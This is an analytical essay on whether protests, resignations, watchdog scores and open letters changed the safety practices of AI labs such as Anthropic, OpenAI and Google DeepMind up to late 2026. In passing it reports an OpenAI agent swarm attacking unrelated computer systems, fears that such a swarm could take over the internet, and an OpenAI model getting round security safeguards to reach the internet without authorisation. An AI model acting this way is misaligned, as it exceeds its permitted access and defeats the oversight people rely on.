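Callender says several Anthropic employees spoke to him and were sympathetic, the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) reports. He also said he didn't want his hunger strike to go beyond 40 days, because he wanted to avoid bringing the company bad publicity. His account is some evidence against the idea that direct protest makes staff stop listening. But employees who resent a hunger striker are likely to walk past without talking, so he would mostly hear from the friendly ones.

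### What campaigners lose by staying outside

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, worries that campaigning often makes campaigners careless. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he compares radicals, who seek sweeping political change, with moderates, who try to get AI companies to adopt fairly cheap safety measures. He spends much of his time trying to persuade company staff, who know the technology and their employer's politics, so he has to get the details right. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and pay less attention, and he thinks this often leads radicals to repeat slogans.

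If Shlegeris is right, a movement that shifts towards protest will gradually have less to offer safety staff, who need workable proposals more than slogans. He still calls activism very promising, and he says the advantages of working as a moderate aren't strong evidence that moderates are right. He wants activists to study the risks and guard against them.

A PauseAI volunteer who had worked in machine learning replied that the group did care about such details. One recent campaign concerned particular testing commitments that Google DeepMind had broken, and the organisers had considered how DeepMind's staff would feel. The volunteer admitted to struggling to have real two-way conversations with people at frontier labs, and called this a trade-off. This admission supports part of Shlegeris's case because the volunteer had good reason to deny the problem.

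Other readers thought moderates had worse problems. Moderates who get to know company staff find it harder to believe that the staff are doing harm, and those who depend on good relations may end up asking only for what the company would accept. One reader argued that large decisions inside companies depend much more on alliances than on technical knowledge. If so, a moderate with an excellent testing method could influence how a company trains a model but not whether it does. A defender of the approach, when asked what talking to company staff had achieved, pointed to AI companies' research on "AI control", meaning ways to stop a model doing harm even if it has harmful goals, and to Google DeepMind's plans to use some of it. This is a gain for safety staff, but far short of the pause that the radicals want.

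### Blockades, threats and locked offices

After splitting from PauseAI, StopAI directed its civil disobedience at OpenAI. In February 2025 police arrested protesters who had locked the front doors of an OpenAI office in San Francisco. That November a member of the group's legal defence team walked on stage during a public interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and served him with a subpoena. In early December the authorities jailed Reichstadter for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises, according to Fortune (2026).

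An alleged threat later that year gave employees reason to fear for their lives, whereas blocking a door only stops them from getting to work, including those who agree with the protesters. Fortune reports that Sam Kirchner, one of StopAI's founders, allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another of its leaders, during a dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Before dawn on 21 November 2025, Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of the group.

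Later that day OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. An internal message quoted in Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* warned that a StopAI activist had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had been to its offices before. The company told staff to take off their badges when they left and not to wear clothes with its logo. StopAI identified the activist as Kirchner, distanced itself from him and said it was committed to nonviolence. He was still missing the following April, when an attack on Altman brought StopAI and PauseAI under scrutiny. StopAI then said it had removed Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025.

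The lockdown is the clearest evidence that a threat can make it harder for staff and outsiders to talk. An employee who has to hide a badge is unlikely to stop and talk to a stranger with a placard, and might feel less free to defend campaigners at work. But nobody has shown that the alarm led managers to take safety staff less seriously, or that its effect on contact lasted. A year later, employees of a different lab were apparently willing to talk to Callender on the pavement.

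Police also arrested about four of the more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's offices on 19 November 2026, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). A manager would therefore be wrong to treat the whole crowd as a security risk. A security team might still do so after a year like this one, because it will get far more blame for missing an attacker than for keeping a peaceful critic away. Pho thinks AI safety advocates are less open to drastic measures than their warnings of apocalypse might suggest.

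### Discrediting the whole cause

A writer on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, agrees with PauseAI's goal and likes its members, but wants it to change almost everything it does. The writer argues that the public associates activists with damaging artworks, blocking roads and lying about opponents. PauseAI does none of this, but the writer thinks it looks like the groups that do, and so makes people trust arguments about AI safety less. One reader complained that the post offered no analysis that could change anyone's mind. The protest experiments support only part of the argument, because they found that extreme tactics made movements less popular, and a small lawful march isn't extreme.

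In another debate, a critic of small protests feared that many people would first hear about the danger from AI through "those crazy fringe protestors", and that a lab could pay for articles linking the protestors to vandals. A PauseAI organiser replied that large protests almost always grow out of small ones. Someone else recalled that campaigns over internet freedom and a German railway station had started large. Others pointed out that the station's opponents could draw on decades of environmental protest, just as Germany's environmental movement was ready to organise marches after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

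PauseAI's protests in San Francisco were attracting a steady 25 to 40 people at the time. In November 2026, around a hundred people came to Anthropic's offices in the rain, although the organisers had only a couple of days to prepare, according to Digital Journal's *We don't want to die* (2026). A different coalition held that event, so the earlier protests may have contributed little to the turnout. Still, the turnout fits the organiser's model better than the fear that small protests would put people off the cause.

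Opponents have already used StopAI's troubles against the much wider group of people who warn of AI doom. After the OpenAI lockdown, Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* cited Kirchner's alleged threat as a reason to confront how talk of AI doom can lead to violence. A similar argument could apply to the many safety staff who say that AI could kill everyone, even if they have never attended a protest. A manager could cite it as a reason to ignore their warnings, though nobody has documented a case of this.

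The political backlash is larger and has less to do with protest. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI faster and oppose most efforts to slow it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", in a post reproduced by Newcomer. Regulatory capture here means getting the government to write rules that protect established firms from new competitors. In September 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported an effort by Trump's allies to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

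These attacks could weaken safety staff at Anthropic by making caution politically damaging, which would raise the cost c in the adoption rule. They might also give Amodei a reason to distance himself from activists, although Sun's account doesn't connect the two. But Sacks was objecting to Anthropic's own warnings and its support for regulation, which would have existed without any protesters.

Industry spending on elections could weaken safety staff at every lab. Axios reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections), has raised more than $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investment firm a16z and others. Anthropic's competitors have generally backed funds that promote innovation and oppose a patchwork of state laws. If such funds make strict laws less likely, managers have less to fear from regulation,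 and safety staff lose some of the outside pressure that might have helped them. Brockman's donation also shows OpenAI's safety staff that one of their most senior managers is paying to resist rules that many of them may want. AI companies have commercial reasons to fight regulation even without protests, so the donation isn't evidence that protests turned him against regulation.

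## What labs did after public pressure

AI companies sometimes give in to their critics. In May 2024, OpenAI backed down in less than a week over the contracts it made departing employees sign.

### OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked people who left to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit over safety, had refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. On 18 May Sam Altman said the clause embarrassed him and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then reported on internal documents, and by 23 May OpenAI was telling former staff that it released them from the promise.

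Staff and former staff wanted this change, journalists made it urgent, and OpenAI acted within six days. OpenAI had other reasons to back down. A court might have refused to enforce the clause, and two leaders of OpenAI's safety research, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned that same week. OpenAI gave up little by backing down, but the change strengthened the position of safety staff, because managers have more to fear from a resignation if the person leaving can explain it in public.

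On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for more protection. They requested an anonymous way to take concerns to boards and regulators, and freedom to go public if that failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. No lab is known to have accepted all of these requests. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, later gave certain whistleblowers some of this protection.

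### Google DeepMind's testing promises, 2025

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models before release and to disclose what part outsiders played in testing. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish a safety document until weeks later. PauseAI called this a broken promise and protested outside DeepMind's London offices in June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that asked Google to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and name its outside testers.

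Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. But when it launched Gemini 3 that November, about three months after the letter, it published safety documents with the model and named the UK's AI Security Institute among the testers with early access, which is close to what the letter had asked for. By then Google had also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California had passed SB 53, so it had legal reasons to publish promptly too. DeepMind's safety staff may well have wanted the same thing, since testers generally prefer to finish before a launch, but none is known to have said that the campaign helped.

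### Watchdog groups

Watchdog groups specialise in complaints like PauseAI's about Google. AI Lab Watch, a website that Zach Stein-Perlman launched in 2024, scored labs against a weighted list of things they ought to do. The Midas Project looks for missed deadlines and quiet changes to company policies. The Future of Life Institute has outside experts grade each company in several areas for its AI Safety Index. In July 2025 the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+, and no company got better than a D for its planning against existential risks.

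The most traceable change involves xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It missed its own deadline of 10 May 2025 for a finished safety framework, and the Midas Project publicly pointed this out. xAI published a framework in August. It had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code a few weeks earlier, which explains the publication at least as well as the criticism does, especially given the three-month delay.

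Safety staff have said little in public about whether they use the scores. The scores could plausibly reach managers through recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) recalls asking people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. A grade could give candidates something specific to mention. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the tactic but worries that candidates may cite a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits care about.

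### The RSP change and the march for a conditional pause, 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The change meant that watchdogs could no longer hold the company to that commitment, and it removed one of the few formal grounds on which a safety employee could have demanded a halt.

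In March, protesters marched to ask the labs' chief executives for a weaker promise, to pause if the other labs did too. None is known to have made that promise in response. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind came closest when he said he would support a pause if everyone joined it, but he said this in January, before the march.

Many lab employees agreed with part of the marchers' reasoning. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the lab employees' July call for tools to slow automated AI development, describes each company as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask for a pause. The statement had 1,134 signatures by 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Signatories included Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief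 scientist, so this was hardly a staff protest against management. The march may have made it easier to sign, but the reason the employees gave was that their companies believed they were close to automating AI research.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wasn't on a safety team. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and accused both of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself.

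According to the summary in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. In Coxon's account, researchers saw the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone, and suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

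The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the blogger paddo put the first post at 169 million views by 13 September, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI. Coxon had planned for attention, giving the Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview that ran 18 minutes before he posted. But paddo attributes most of the reach to current lab employees who publicly agreed with Coxon.

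The most important of them was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote the next day, and he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Pachocki said the moment called for extreme caution.

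Coxon's resignation gave people who stayed an opportunity to speak. Hubinger could probably have published the same estimate a week earlier, but far fewer people would have noticed. After a resignation, managers who want to dismiss the complaint have to explain why the company's own experts share it.

#### Amodei's answer

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. The New York Times noted the timing in a passage that appears in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). According to paddo, Amodei told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

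The essay's tone was considerably different from that of *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), which in January had criticised "doomerism" and complained that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had demanded extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. By September, Amodei wanted to slow the rate at which models improved. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons, and Coxon isn't one of them. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

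Amodei proposed that each lab give a team of outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a worldwide agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said explicitly that pacing didn't mean halting training, so he rejected the only remedy Coxon had named.

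Amodei could have prepared much of this before Coxon resigned. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had already spent a year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. Two days before the essay, Fortune noted that the company had recently said it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' July statement, which he linked to. This is the best evidence in the essay of influence from staff, and the statement predates the resignation by six weeks.

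Commercial interest might also explain the essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing everyone down. He also objected to the industry setting its own speed. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded more favourably to the proposal than they had to the protesters who marched in March.

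#### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic kept its one firm promise in about a month. On 15 October, it announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees got desks and company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). By then Anthropic had a second reason to act, because on 29 September it had joined five other companies in a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu characterised the accord's terms as instructions to the companies to press ahead and police themselves (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

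The new terms gave METR more freedom. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) still fell under the old terms, which let Anthropic veto publication entirely, though Anthropic neither vetoed the review nor removed anything from it. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't block a report (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can still remove confidential information.

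METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, including one that was awkward for the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, as the company had claimed, but that those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. Employees who suspected this could now cite an outside assessment.

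#### The delayed training run

On 30 November, twelve weeks after Coxon resigned, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company would use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic could extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the delay did not affect models already on sale.

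| Step | Announced | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | 12 September | Working since October; first findings published 5 November |
| Shared limits on the pace of AI | 12 September | A proposal that needs other companies and governments |
| Pretraining postponed by at least six weeks | 30 November | In progress |
| More than 100 builders moved to safety and security | 30 November | In progress, after dozens of earlier moves |
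| 14-day wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | 30 November | Promised as an experiment |

If the transfers go ahead, safety teams will gain the staff they usually lack. The delay also gives them time before a model exists, when changing course is easier than just before a launch. Nobody outside the company has confirmed how many people have moved or what authority the newcomers have.

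### Critics of Anthropic in October and November 2026

Coxon's resignation was one of several pressures on Anthropic before the delay. In October Nathan Calvin of Encode publicly listed nine of the company's actions that he thought conflicted with its professed caution. One was sharing with Congress a draft bill, which leaked, that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. In a long reply, Amodei wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost daily, and conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. On 30 November he wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. He had already fought an attempt to override state laws in 2025, so Calvin may have pushed him back towards an earlier position rather than changed his mind.

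Other critics attacked the company as a whole. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the MisAnthropic Statement, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and the organisers cited the weakened RSP. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Coxon spoke at the Ban RSI rally the next day.

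Insiders added to the pressure. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic told Axios it might slow down or hold back six days before Amodei announced the delay. A letter from Shaya Zarkesh to former colleagues, which raised doubts about compromises inside Anthropic, appeared the same month.

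Not all employees want more caution, however. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) mentions earlier Axios reporting that some Anthropic staff expected humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. Amodei rejected that idea and disputed the reporting.

The rally's organisers wanted a verifiable plan to refrain from recursive self-improvement (RSI). The closest thing Anthropic announced was the 14-day wait, but a lab that waits two weeks and then uses its new model to build the next one is still doing what the protesters want to ban. Amodei called the wait a small first step towards a speed limit, and suggested that legislators consider 60 to 90 days. Nolan presents these proposals as an attempt to address the critics' concerns, but RSI had already been Amodei's first worry in September.

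Amodei described the delay as proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. He said Anthropic wanted to hold itself "to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), but he still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

There were several other possible reasons. METR had published its warning about the threshold 25 days earlier. Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and calls for new restrictions on AI were growing in Washington. There were also rumours that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption, and on 5 December it and OpenAI acknowledged in a joint statement that they had found cryptographic weaknesses. Anthropic had also finished raising $81 billion from investors, so it no longer had to worry that a delay would disrupt the share sale. Its shares rose about 7% after the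 announcement, which suggests that this much caution hurt it less than managers might have feared.

### Who asked, and for how much

Pressure led by insiders has a better record than pressure from outsiders. OpenAI dropped its exit terms in six days, and Amodei used language from the employees' statement within seven weeks. Campaigns by outsiders produced either slower changes that new laws could also explain or no visible change. Insiders know which clause or test matters, but they also relied on outsiders. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign hurt OpenAI only after Vox reported the terms, and Coxon arranged newspaper coverage before he posted.

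Insiders also tended to ask for less. Releasing people from a contract is a much smaller concession than pausing AI development, so their success may have depended on the size of the request rather than on who made it. Two cases help to separate these explanations. Coxon, an insider, made a very broad demand for a temporary ban on improving models, which Amodei rejected while agreeing with much of his diagnosis. Calvin, an outsider, made some narrow complaints, and Amodei conceded several of them. This suggests that the size of the request matters more, but two cases at one company under the same chief executive are weak evidence.

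Even a clear sequence of events can mislead about cause, because insiders, protesters and managers were often reacting to the same news. The Hugging Face incident alarmed Amodei, and AI's growing role in building its successors alarmed him, Coxon and the July signatories. Anthropic might therefore have invited evaluators in and delayed training even if Coxon had stayed. OpenAI offers a partial comparison, since Coxon accused both companies equally, and its case suggests that a lab can slow down for reasons that have little to do with activists. Lotz reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

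The choice of cases also makes public campaigns look more important than they are. People remember a resignation that preceded a policy change but forget the letters that nobody answered, and there is no public record when safety staff quietly persuade a manager. Executives' explanations don't settle whether pressure worked, because a company that admits to yielding invites more of it, and campaigners have every reason to claim credit. Dated drafts would be better evidence. If Anthropic had already written its plan for outside evaluators by August, Coxon can have affected only when the company announced the plan and how many people paid attention.
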